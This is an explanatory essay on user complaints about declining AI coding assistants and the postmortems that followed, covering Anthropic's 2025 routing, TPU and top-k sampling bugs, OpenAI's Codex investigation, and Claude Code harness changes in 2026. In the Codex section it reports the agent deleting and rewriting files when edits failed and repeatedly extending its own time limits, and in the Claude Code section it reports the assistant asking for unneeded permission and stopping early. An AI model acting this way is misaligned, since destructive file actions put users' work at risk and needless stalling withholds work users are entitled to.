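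Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered someone's request, that person's next messages were likely to go to the same server. Suppose that 100 programmers each send 50 messages and 16% of requests are misrouted, producing 800 poor answers. If the load balancer chose a server afresh for every message, each programmer would get about eight poor answers and notice the same moderate decline. If it always kept each programmer on the same server, 16 of them would get only poor answers and think Claude had become useless, while the other 84 would get none and see no reason for the complaints. Anthropic's routing fell somewhere between these extremes.

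About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This could happen even if only a small share of all requests were misrouted, because people use Claude Code often. Someone who starts 45 separate sessions, each with a 0.8% chance of landing on the wrong server, has a 30% chance of landing there at least once.

In the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's postmortem, one reader called the 30% figure "weasel wording" because it seemed to include subscribers who had not used Claude Code at all that month. An Anthropic employee replied that it covered only people who had made a request in the period, and the company reworded the post. Another reader thought that "one message is basically nothing", but others pointed out that a user on a sticky connection would seldom get just one bad answer. Anthropic did not publish how many people had one bad message and how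 many had hundreds, so nobody outside the company can say how much damage the bug did.

The bug affected very few requests made through cloud companies. It misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and fewer than four in a million on Google's Vertex AI. The Vertex AI figure is consistent with the report from the programmer who used Claude through Google and never noticed a decline. Amazon runs Bedrock, but the service uses Anthropic's load-balancing software, so the same error could occur there.

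Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September and described the incident as resolved on 9 September. It later reported that the fix did not reach all of its own platforms and Google's until 16 September, and was still being rolled out to Bedrock on 17 September. Some customers' requests could therefore still have been misrouted after Anthropic said the incident was resolved.

Anthropic did not explain why servers built for long requests gave worse answers to short ones. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that these servers ran a differently trained version of the model. A Hacker News reader suspected that the servers compressed the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, to fit a million tokens into memory.

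Another reader blamed the way a model tracks word order, using numbers that encode each token's position. Engineers can make a model trained on texts of up to 200,000 tokens handle a million by, roughly, dividing every position by five, which keeps the numbers in the range used in training. Neighboring words then appear closer together than they did in training. The developers of Qwen, a family of open models, warn that common software applies the same adjustment to texts of every length, which may worsen the models' performance on short ones.

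Any of these guesses could be right. Compressing the cache would be a kind of quantization, and a model with different training would be a different model under the same name. In either case, users who suspected quantization or a model swap would have been partly right about what they were served, though wrong about how it happened.

### Thai greetings in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimization then occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the given context. A user who asked a question in English might see "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the answer. Others saw Chinese characters or obvious syntax errors in code.

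This resembles the nonsense ChatGPT produced in February 2024, which also came from a fault in the arithmetic just before the software chooses a token. Claude's stray tokens were rare enough that most answers still read normally. A stray token in a program can look like careless work, whereas a Thai word in an English paragraph is plainly a malfunction. A programmer who saw only the code errors therefore had good reason to suspect a less intelligent model rather than a broken server.

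The dates match Anthropic's notice of 29 August, which Willison quoted on his blog. In it, Anthropic blamed a rollout of the inference stack for poor answers from Opus 4.1 but did not mention Sonnet 4. The company had withdrawn the change from Opus 4.1 by 28 August, but did not withdraw it from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic has not named the optimization or given the share of requests it affected.

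Anthropic now checks new deployments for unexpected characters. That should catch Thai in an English answer, though it would probably miss a misplaced bracket.

### How the sampling code lost the likeliest token

Most of the technical detail Anthropic gave concerned a fault in the code that picks each token. Before drawing a token at random, this code discards unlikely ones. It can do this with top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a combined probability, and with top-k, which keeps the *k* most likely tokens.

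*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a company runs a model correctly, describes common software that applies top-k and then top-p. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With *k* set to 4, the software discards the fifth. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, it keeps the third token because the first two add up to 0.85, and it discards the fourth. It then draws from the remaining three.

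Finding the *k* largest numbers in a long list, an operation called top-k, is slow on chips designed for multiplying large tables of numbers. It was slower still for Anthropic, whose models are too big for one chip and run across tens of them. The company therefore used an approximate version. *JAX*, the programming library Anthropic used for this code, includes one with a default target of finding 95% of the true top *k*, according to its documentation. Anthropic did not say what target it used.

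The JAX function is based on a 2022 method described in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*. The method splits the list into equal chunks, takes the largest number from each, then sorts those numbers and returns the top *k*. If two of the top *k* numbers in the full list fall into the same chunk, the method misses the smaller one. With 1,000 chunks and the numbers in random order, the second-largest number has a 0.1% chance of being dropped because it shares a chunk with the largest. The 40th-largest is dropped if it shares a chunk with any of the 39 larger numbers, which happens about 3.8% of the time.

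The largest number overall is always the largest in its chunk, so when this method works as designed, it can lose tokens further down the list but never the most probable one. Anthropic similarly wrote in a footnote that the approximation accepts errors only among the least likely tokens, which shouldn't affect quality. Losing the most probable token therefore meant that something in the operation was broken, not simply that Anthropic had set the approximation too loosely.

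#### Two ways of rounding

The fault's history began with a different fault, which concerned rounding. Computers can store a number in fp32, a format that uses 32 bits and is accurate to about seven significant digits, or in bf16, which uses 16 bits and is accurate to two or three. In a tutorial from PyTorch, another programming library, 1.00390625 is unchanged in fp32 but becomes exactly 1.0 in bf16. Developers accept the lost precision because bf16 numbers take half the memory and TPUs multiply them quickly.

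Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, or about 0.002. Suppose a model gives "return" a probability of 0.4005 and "print" a probability of 0.4001. In bf16 both round to 205/512, about 0.4004, so they tie, and software that breaks ties by position in the list may pick "print". In fp32 the two probabilities stay distinct, and "return" ranks higher.

Anthropic's models computed these probabilities in bf16. But the part of a TPU that handled the next steps works natively in fp32, and the XLA compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, kept some steps in fp32 by default to save time. Different steps of the same program could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable.

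Such a disagreement can remove the most probable token. In a hypothetical example, one step finds that the highest probability in fp32 is 0.4005, and the next step keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high. "Return" has a probability of 0.4005 in fp32 but 0.4004 in bf16, so it is dropped. Using either format in every step would have prevented this.

#### The workaround and what it hid

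In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and engineers added a workaround. By August 2025, they had traced the problem to the mixing of bf16 and fp32. They deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mixed precision, and removed the workaround because they believed this solved the underlying problem.

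The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in the approximate top-k operation, so removing it after fixing only the first fault exposed the second. Without the workaround, the operation could pick entirely the wrong tokens, though only at some batch sizes and with some model setups. The errors also depended on which operations ran just before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

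Losing the most probable token does more damage when the model was confident in it. If five words could each continue a sentence equally well, losing one makes little difference. But suppose a line of code needs a closing bracket, and the model gives the bracket a probability of 97%, a comma 2% and a semicolon 1%. Without the bracket, the comma's probability rises to two-thirds and the semicolon's to one-third, and the line will be wrong either way. Code often has only one correct next token, so a bug like this would do more harm there than in conversation.

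The number of people affected by the bug is less clear. Anthropic confirmed it only on Haiku 3.5, its smallest model, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. The status notice of 9 September had listed Sonnet 4 as affected without qualification. Claude Code subscribers mostly used Sonnet and Opus, so of the three bugs, this one has the weakest proven link to the complaints about Claude Code, although Anthropic explained it most fully.

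Anthropic also gave two dates for the deployment that exposed the fault, 25 August in its summary of the bug and 26 August in its technical account. 26 August is more likely because it also appears in the status notice.

Even specialists have confused the two TPU bugs. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, wrote that the bug that dropped the most likely tokens had produced the Thai and Chinese characters. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed those characters to the other bug, a misconfiguration that raised the probability of tokens that did not fit the context.

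Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, moved some further steps to fp32 and began working on the compiler fault with the engineers responsible for XLA on TPUs. "Model quality is non-negotiable," the company wrote, "so we accepted the minor efficiency impact." It had also just found that the exact operation was no longer as slow as before, which probably made the decision easier.

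### Why Anthropic took so long to find the bugs

Before releasing a change to its servers, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try it out, and deployed it to a small group of servers. None of these checks revealed the problem. Anthropic said one reason was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". On a coding benchmark that scores only the finished program, Claude can write a stray character, see the error message, correct the line and still pass. A customer doing the same task sees the mistake and waits longer for the result.

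The tests were also too noisy to detect rare faults. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about four tasks in a 500-task benchmark will be affected, and failing all four would lower the score by less than one percentage point. A test run on correctly configured servers would not reveal a routing error, because the error was in sending customers' requests to the wrong servers.

Privacy rules slowed the engineers further. Anthropic limits when its staff can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. If someone described a bad session on Reddit but never clicked "thumbs down", the engineers might have had a date and a complaint but no transcript to help them reproduce the fault. One reader asked whether Anthropic's terms of service really restricted its access this much. Another replied that a company's internal controls can be stricter than its terms require,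 and it is plausible that engineers debugging a server would not have immediate access to customers' chats.

Engineers also had trouble connecting complaints to particular changes. Symptoms and their frequency varied by platform, so the reports together looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first suspect a load-balancing change that seemed ordinary. The company had reversed the faulty Opus 4.1 deployment the day before, so it might have expected an improvement rather than a new problem.

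Anthropic credited users with helping to isolate the bugs, and it repaired Opus 3 as a direct result of their reports. Most of these users were wrong about the cause, but their accounts of what Claude had done were still useful.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the servers customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. The programmer Mike Hearn thought these measures did not address the main problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that he was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Routing and top-k selection can be tested this way because they are ordinary software with right and wrong results, although a whole language model cannot.

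Hearn's criticism is strongest for the routing error, since an engineer could have sent a short request through the load balancer and checked where it went. A test of the top-k operation alone might well have passed, because the fault depended on the batch size and the neighboring operations. Roune, who led the software work on Google's third-generation TPUs, has described a way to look for that sort of bug. At one company, he wrote a program that turned each existing test into about 20 by complicating it in ways that should not change the answer.

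Roune considers XLA the best-tested compiler of its kind, but he thought the approximate top-k operation had not been tested enough. He ranked intermittent bugs that give wrong answers without an error message as the most dangerous kind, because they can escape testing and then go unnoticed for a long time.

### The users' theories and the disclosed causes

Users were right that Claude had got worse, as The Decoder also concluded. Anthropic's claim that "infrastructure bugs alone" caused the reported problems is harder to accept in full. At least one user complained about Opus in the first week of August, but none of the three bugs affected an Opus model before 25 August. On 9 September the company was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1, but the postmortem lists no fault in that model after 28 August. Those complaints may have been due to rising expectations, bad luck or another fault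 that nobody found. One Hacker News reader got much better results by going back to a month-old version of Claude Code. Unless that was luck, the harness was partly to blame, and Anthropic did not discuss it.

The postmortem did not support the theory that Anthropic had quantized Claude to save money. Its remark about bf16 covers only the final probabilities, though one reader took it to mean that the whole model runs at 16 bits. The timing, which relies on Anthropic's own dates, is better evidence against the theory. The problems ended one after another as Anthropic reversed specific changes, whereas a company that had switched to cheaper, lower-precision models would have little reason to switch back after ten days. The Hacker News reader who had guessed at a problem with floating-point arithmetic came closest to explaining the top-k bug, although that bug began with some steps being more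 precise than the rest.

People who thought Anthropic had secretly replaced the model may have been right about a minority of requests. If Kellogg's guess about the long-context servers is correct, some customers who asked for the usual Sonnet 4 got answers from a different version. But Anthropic would then have been sending short requests to servers built for much longer ones, which would be an unlikely way to save money.

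The one precise time in the postmortem is evidence against the belief that Claude got worse at busy hours. Misrouting was worst during an hour on 31 August, the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, when fewer programmers were probably working. Still, users could have seen answers get worse at particular hours without anyone at Anthropic intending or knowing it, because the top-k fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes depend on how many people are using a server. This is only a possibility, since Anthropic did not disclose which batch sizes were affected and confirmed the fault only in Haiku 3.5.

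#### What the denial covers

Anthropic denied lowering quality because of demand or server load. The disclosed causes are consistent with that denial, which is about the company's decisions, but handling demand did contribute to the problems. A change to load balancing spread the routing error to many more people. A speed optimization caused the Thai characters, and Anthropic had chosen approximate top-k because the exact version was too slow.

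Users who suspected that efficiency had something to do with the decline were right, though in a looser sense than they meant. Companies that serve millions of people on scarce chips keep changing their software to get more from each chip, and every change can introduce a fault. Anthropic accepted that risk, and it also knowingly accepted one small inaccuracy, the occasional loss of very unlikely tokens. Neither was deliberate degradation, because the decline that customers noticed came from errors the company did not know about and fixed when it found them.

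Whether Anthropic really did not know is still an open question. In a post quoted by InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologized for "a rough summer" and wrote that there had been capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Suspicious customers had proposed a capacity shortage as the motive. The shortage gave Anthropic a reason to save computing power, which it had already done openly with the new usage limits.

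### Objections and supporting evidence

Some readers did not believe the account at all. One thought it impossible that an infrastructure change could lower quality and go unnoticed for weeks. (Anthropic had in fact noticed the complaints, but could not tell what was causing them.)

Research on other serving software suggests that such delays are common. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 "silent errors", in which the software keeps running without any warning but gives worse answers. The errors come from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models. One fault in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test by nearly 30%. When asked to total a sandwich order of $15, $3 and $2, the model added $15 three times. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause.

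Gu and colleagues studied the 70 errors that developers had resolved. About 31% came from the general logic of the serving program, 26% from the way it implemented a particular model, 24% from the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, and 19% purely from numerical precision. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a larger survey by Liu and others of 929 bugs in five serving programs. More than 35% of those bugs caused wrong output or hanging rather than a crash.

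Volunteers and companies develop these programs in public, and they have no subscribers to shortchange. The errors therefore show that quality can fall badly without anyone intending it, and that Anthropic's bugs are of a familiar kind, but they can't confirm Anthropic's account of its own servers.

Outsiders can check parts of this account. The JAX documentation describes the approximate operation, and anyone can reproduce the rounding in bf16. Anthropic published a short program that triggers the top-k bug on a TPU but gives correct results on a CPU. It wrote that it had also sent the program to the engineers who developed the algorithm. Inventing the bug would have been risky, because those engineers could easily have contradicted Anthropic.

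People at rival companies had some incentive to find flaws in Anthropic's explanation, but they treated it as credible. Clive Chan of OpenAI praised the debugging and the write-up. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the downsides for customers. Neither had seen Anthropic's logs, so their reactions show only that experts found the mechanisms believable.

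The routing error is harder to check, although it probably did the most damage to Claude Code users. Outsiders have no program that reproduces it, and the shares of 0.8%, 16% and 30% all come from records that only Anthropic holds. But a company inventing an excuse would probably have left out details this embarrassing. Anthropic admitted that nearly a third of Claude Code's active users had been affected, and that its own engineers had removed the workaround hiding the top-k fault.

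Other critics believed the explanation but wanted more. Kellogg appreciated the details but called them "the minimum level of transparency". A reader on Hacker News complained that Anthropic had given no rate for the compiler bug. A subscriber paying $200 a month was annoyed that the company had offered no credits. The postmortem supplied the causes and repair dates demanded in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, but not the refunds or the public chart of coding scores.

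Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed so much detail but thought the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had "taken a notable hit". If so, the damage did not reverse a longer improvement in opinion on Reddit. According to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, the share of favorable Reddit posts about Anthropic's models rose from about 20% in late 2023 to 35% in late 2025, while the share of unfavorable ones fell from 49% to 27%.

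The reader who had wanted a rate for the compiler bug accepted that this decline was unintentional, but expected that companies would be tempted to serve cheaper imitations of their models once investors stopped covering their losses. Customers can measure downtime and hold a supplier to a contract about it, but they have no comparable measure of a model's quality, so they could not prove a decline or claim compensation for it. Another reader proposed that Anthropic label each answer with the hardware platform that produced it, even if only as A, B or C. In August 2025, such labels might have let users discover that the Thai characters came from only one of the three platforms.

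## Investigations of Codex, Claude Code and ChatGPT's goblins, October 2025 to April 2026

Many programmers who lost patience with Claude in September 2025 said they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Within weeks, Codex users were complaining too. According to Tibo and the Codex team, public reports of poor performance increased around the 15 September launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's staff had seen no decline when they used Codex themselves, or in its main usage figures.

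### Codex and the search for one big fault

Some complaints were about speed. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that coding tasks took four to seven times as long as they had with GPT-4.1. The user said the tasks were too basic for deeper reasoning to excuse the delay. But GPT-4.1 answers without reasoning first, so this was a difference between two models, not a sign that either had become worse.

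Others thought people had started using Codex differently. One person on X suggested Codex was so good that people gave it harder tasks, saw it fail more often and "just assumed the model got worse" (quoted in Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*).

OpenAI announced an investigation on 24 October and published the results a week later. It first made its own employees use exactly the same setup as customers. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn features on for some users and off for others, because each flag could make Codex differ between users. A small team then spent the week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time.

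| Suspected cause | How the team tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some hardware gives worse answers | Evaluations on each type of hardware | Slightly worse on some older machines, which OpenAI removed |
| Repeated summarizing of long sessions | Evaluations with different numbers of summaries | Worse with each summary |
| A fault in choosing tokens | Examined replies that switched language | Bug found, in under 0.25% of sessions |
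| Newer versions of the Codex program | Evaluations on every version from 0.40 | No decline |
| Two months of changes to prompts | Evaluations | No decline |
| Web search | Evaluations with search on | No decline |
| The API that carries requests to the model | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the tokens sent | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on quality |
| Codex working in the wrong folder | Checked how common the error was | No change |

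The team concluded that the complaints came from a combination of small faults and gradual changes in how people used Codex, rather than from a single large fault.

To find the weak hardware, the engineers also trained statistical models to predict whether users would keep coming back from one hour to the next, using the hardware, software version, time of day and type of subscription. Return rates had misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, because people came back to a version that flattered them. The Codex team used return rates more safely, to compare people who had the same product on different machines, and checked the result with evaluations.

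Summarizing, which OpenAI calls compaction, probably affected more people. After the second compaction in a session, the model worked from a summary of a summary. If a programmer had said at the start never to touch a certain file, every summary had to include that instruction for the model to keep following it. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so users could see more forgetting even though the model had not changed. OpenAI changed the method to avoid summarizing old summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

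The sampling bug was in code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had seen in training. In one reply, Codex explained some code in English and finished the paragraph in Korean. Like the Thai words in Claude's answers that August, the symptom was conspicuous, but it affected under 0.25% of sessions, so it can't account for most of the complaints.

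Two other findings concerned the model's own behavior. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, which was dangerous if interrupted halfway. It also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. Users had reported that tasks took too long, but OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved.

The person on X was partly right, because users' setups had become more complicated and more of their sessions ran long enough to need compaction. OpenAI did not say how much worse the older machines were or how many people they had served, so outsiders can't tell how many of the complaints its findings explain. The complaints continued. In another forum thread, *GPT 5 & 5.1 Codex quality degrading over last month or so*, a user claimed that a later Codex model was secretly switching to GPT-4o, but did not explain how they knew.

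### A slowdown the Codex team missed

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI released Codex 0.43.0 with a new security measure that deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to the next. Two of them, LD_LIBRARY_PATH and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH, tell a program where to look for shared code libraries.

Codex runs a user's scripts and tests as separate programs, and these now started without the two settings. A script that needed them to find a fast mathematics library could load a slow one instead, or do work on the main processor instead of a graphics chip. It would still give the right answer without an error message, but take much longer. Users who saw only that Codex had become slow had no reason to look for a cause beyond the model or OpenAI's servers.

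The outside developer John Zachary Fitch traced the problem to the security measure and reported it on 8 January 2026. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch wrote that a test calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an 11-fold slowdown. He said work on graphics chips slowed by 100 to 300 times but gave no timings.

OpenAI's engineers accepted the diagnosis and merged a fix the next day. The note attached to the fix confirms that removing the variables "can cause significant performance issues" and says OpenAI had added the measure "because it seemed like a prudent thing to do", without a known security problem in mind. The note also cites an earlier report, so Fitch was not the first to notice. It does not confirm his measurements or his claim that this fault was the main obstacle to Codex managing teams of subagents (copies of the model that take on parts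 of a task).

The fault can't have started the complaints, which began two weeks before version 0.43.0. But it was active throughout the October investigation, and the Codex team had evaluated a range of versions that included it. Those evaluations probably used tasks that didn't depend on specially installed libraries, or scored the code's correctness but not its running time. The measure was also switched off in the builds engineers use for debugging.

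The slowdown may explain some of the retries that the team attributed to the model's persistence. A script that runs 11 times slower than it should will often hit a time limit, and Codex would then retry it with a longer limit.

In this case, unusually, an outsider found a cause that OpenAI had looked for and missed. Fitch could find it because OpenAI publishes Codex's code, and because the fault occurred on his own computer, where he could compare the settings inside and outside Codex. He could not have found the weak hardware in OpenAI's data centers this way.

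### Claude Code users examine their own logs

Complaints about Claude Code grew from early March 2026, and by mid-April most of the previous summer's theories had resurfaced. Axios reported a new suspicion that Anthropic was diverting scarce computing power to Mythos, a larger model it had not yet released to the public.

Anthropic had given people some reason to suspect a shortage. On 26 March, it announced that it would "manage growing demand" by making subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. VentureBeat reported that about 7% of users would reach limits they had not reached before.

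This time, some users had better evidence than memories and screenshots, because Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's own computer. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

Her main finding was that Claude had changed how it worked. From late February into early March, it went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once. It also stopped too early more often, asked for permission it didn't need, and proposed the "simplest fix". In the analysis, the estimated depth of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by about 67% by late February. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* pointed out that Claude wrote the attached report.

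Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered her on GitHub and copied his reply to Hacker News as bcherny. He disputed the part about reasoning. He said Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen, and transcripts saved after that change did not contain it. Someone analyzing those transcripts might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

He then named two changes that did affect how long Claude reasoned. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason at each step. On 3 March, it had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. (The postmortem gives 4 March.)

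Cherny's objection about hidden reasoning was valid for the later transcripts, but it doesn't refute Laurenzo's whole case. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a blog post of 7 April, Anthropic began hiding the reasoning on 5 March, after the drop she reported. Her count of the files Claude read before each edit also did not depend on seeing its reasoning.

Her analysis had other weaknesses. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February, so anyone who compared that spring's Claude with January's was partly comparing two models. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one commenter suggested that the project's code was to blame. If dozens of AI agents had been adding more than 100,000 lines in a weekend, the project might have become too tangled for anyone to maintain. Laurenzo's logs alone can't rule this out, since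 Claude would struggle more in a messier project even if Claude hadn't changed.

Other evidence was much weaker. On 12 April the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on the company's test of how often models make things up, and called this proof that Anthropic had nerfed the model. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. He found that on the six tasks included in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

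### Three changes in seven weeks

In a postmortem published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and reported that the API and the servers that run the models were unaffected.

| Change | Started | Ended | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less thoughtful work |
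| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

The second was the most complicated. When Claude works through a task, the harness normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model can refer to its reasons for earlier actions. Anthropic's servers also cache the results of processing the conversation, so they only need to process what is new. If the user is away for an hour, the servers discard that cache and must process the whole conversation again when the user returns.

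InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* summarizes an extreme example that Cherny gave on Hacker News. A user who returned after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use much of their allowance on one message. Anthropic therefore decided to shorten the conversation by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned.

Because of a bug, the harness kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose Claude had decided before lunch not to rename a function because another team's code depended on it. After lunch, Claude could still see its edits but not its reason for leaving the function alone, so it might rename the function. It would then lose the reasoning behind that step too, once it produced a newer block of reasoning.

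Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the servers could not reuse their cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people's allowances ran out so quickly. The bug appeared on 26 March, the day the company announced the tighter weekday limits, which must have made the two hard to tell apart.

Anthropic's reviews and automated tests missed the bug, partly because a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress it in most of the sessions staff tried. The company described the trigger as a corner case, but it was part of normal use for some customers. Willison counted 11 sessions he had left open to return to, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

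The third change, released with Opus 4.7, was a system prompt instruction for Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic said the instruction had caused the harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

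A drop of 3% on one evaluation would be hard for any single user to detect. It is also small compared with claims like the 47% decline in Claude's code reported by Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Kennedy's figure combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, and may have reflected more than one of the changes.

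### How well the logs matched the postmortem

The symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ judged, but the dates fit much less well. She posted her analysis two weeks before the brevity instruction existed and only a week after the caching bug appeared. The third cause, the lower effort setting, began in March, but the decline in her logs began in February.

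The setting may not have applied to Laurenzo. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that she told Cherny her team had already been using maximum effort and that it had not helped. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who described two weeks of sloppy work although he had "set effort to max". The caching bug affected sessions at any effort level and was active for most of the two weeks before that article, so it could explain his trouble, but it can't explain Laurenzo's February figures.

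Adaptive thinking is a better candidate, because it began on 9 February. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Cherny conceded that the model had sometimes done no reasoning for a step, and he suggested a setting that turned adaptive thinking off. One Hacker News user reported that combining this setting with high or maximum effort restored the old quality, though allowances ran out 40% faster. Another user, noxa, who claimed to have written Laurenzo's report, had tried both settings without success. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so it leaves the earliest part of Laurenzo's evidence unexplained.

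Noxa theorized that Anthropic varied the amount of Claude's reasoning with server load, had cut it to about a tenth for subscribers, and hid the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Nothing in the postmortem supports this. Anthropic said it hid the reasoning because producing summaries of it for the screen took time.

*The Claude Code Nerf* came closer to the right explanation. Two weeks before the postmortem, it correctly argued that the model's weights had not changed and that the cause lay in the software between the model and the user. It wrongly predicted that Anthropic would take no further action. It also claimed that the company had announced none of its changes, but Anthropic had announced in Claude Code itself that it was lowering the effort setting.

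The author blamed the economics of subscriptions. At the prices Amazon charges for the same model, Laurenzo's use in March would have cost $42,121, while she paid $400. A gap that large is a reason a company might want its heaviest users to consume less, but it doesn't show that Anthropic acted for that reason. Anthropic could also have raised its prices or lowered its limits, as it had just done.

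Some complaints also fall outside the dates Anthropic gave. Much of the press coverage appeared between 13 and 16 April, when, by Anthropic's account, it had fixed the first two problems and was about to introduce the third, though news often lags behind events and some people may have been running old versions. The lower effort setting may also have lasted longer for some customers. VentureBeat found that the list of changes for 7 April restored high effort for API, cloud, Team and Enterprise customers but did not mention individual subscribers, and the postmortem does not give a separate date for them. After Anthropic had fixed all three problems, one user told the company that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days.

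### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic repeated its usual denial in the postmortem, but the denial is narrower than it may seem. The caching bug was an accident, but Anthropic added the brevity instruction deliberately, having tested it and having no evidence that it would hurt quality.

The lower effort setting was different, because Anthropic knew from its own tests that it would reduce quality somewhat. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen, and a company has to choose some default. But the change still counts as deliberate degradation for the users who kept the new default, and most did.

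The weights and the servers that run them did not change, so the denial is still literally true if "our models" means only those. But users were complaining about the product, which performs worse when the model has less time to reason.

Anthropic announced this change, so it was not the secret nerfing that users alleged. A message inside Claude Code explained it and let people choose high effort instead, and Cherny said the public changelog also listed it. Some users still missed it, including a programmer on Hacker News who lost about a day because he learned of the new default only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived". But Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant to hide a setting that it showed users when they opened the program.

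Anthropic's reasons for the change are harder to check. It cited waiting times and customers using up their allowances, not a shortage of computing power. Less reasoning saves both the customer's allowance and Anthropic's computing power, so the change itself isn't evidence for either motive. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ doubted Anthropic's reason for the caching change, calling latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions.

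The day after the postmortem, Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. On 6 May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something like 80-fold. The same day, Anthropic announced it would rent an entire data center from Elon Musk's SpaceX and double Claude Code's five-hour limits. Gergely observed in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that the "nerfed" version had conveniently needed less computing power.

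The shortage was evidently real, but the timing doesn't fit well with the theory that it caused the lower effort setting. Anthropic began restoring high effort on 7 April, a month before it announced the new data center. If it had lacked the computing capacity for the extra reasoning in March, it should have had even less to spare in April, when it had more customers.

Anthropic's response to complaints did as much harm as the faults. Users told Nolan and each other that they felt "gaslit", because for weeks staff had pointed them to settings and to the list of changes. On 11 April, the day after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's quality. He may have meant only the claims of secret degradation, but customers did not hear about the bug for another 12 days.

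They also pointed out that Claude Code gives some tasks to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, more often than people expect, and shows this only in its detailed logs. The postmortem didn't mention this. People who suspected that a cheaper model was doing part of the work were right about those tasks.

### Guesses about goblins

The next postmortem concerned GPT-5.5's goblins. In late April 2026, readers found an instruction against them in Codex's public code. The instruction appeared twice and also banned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

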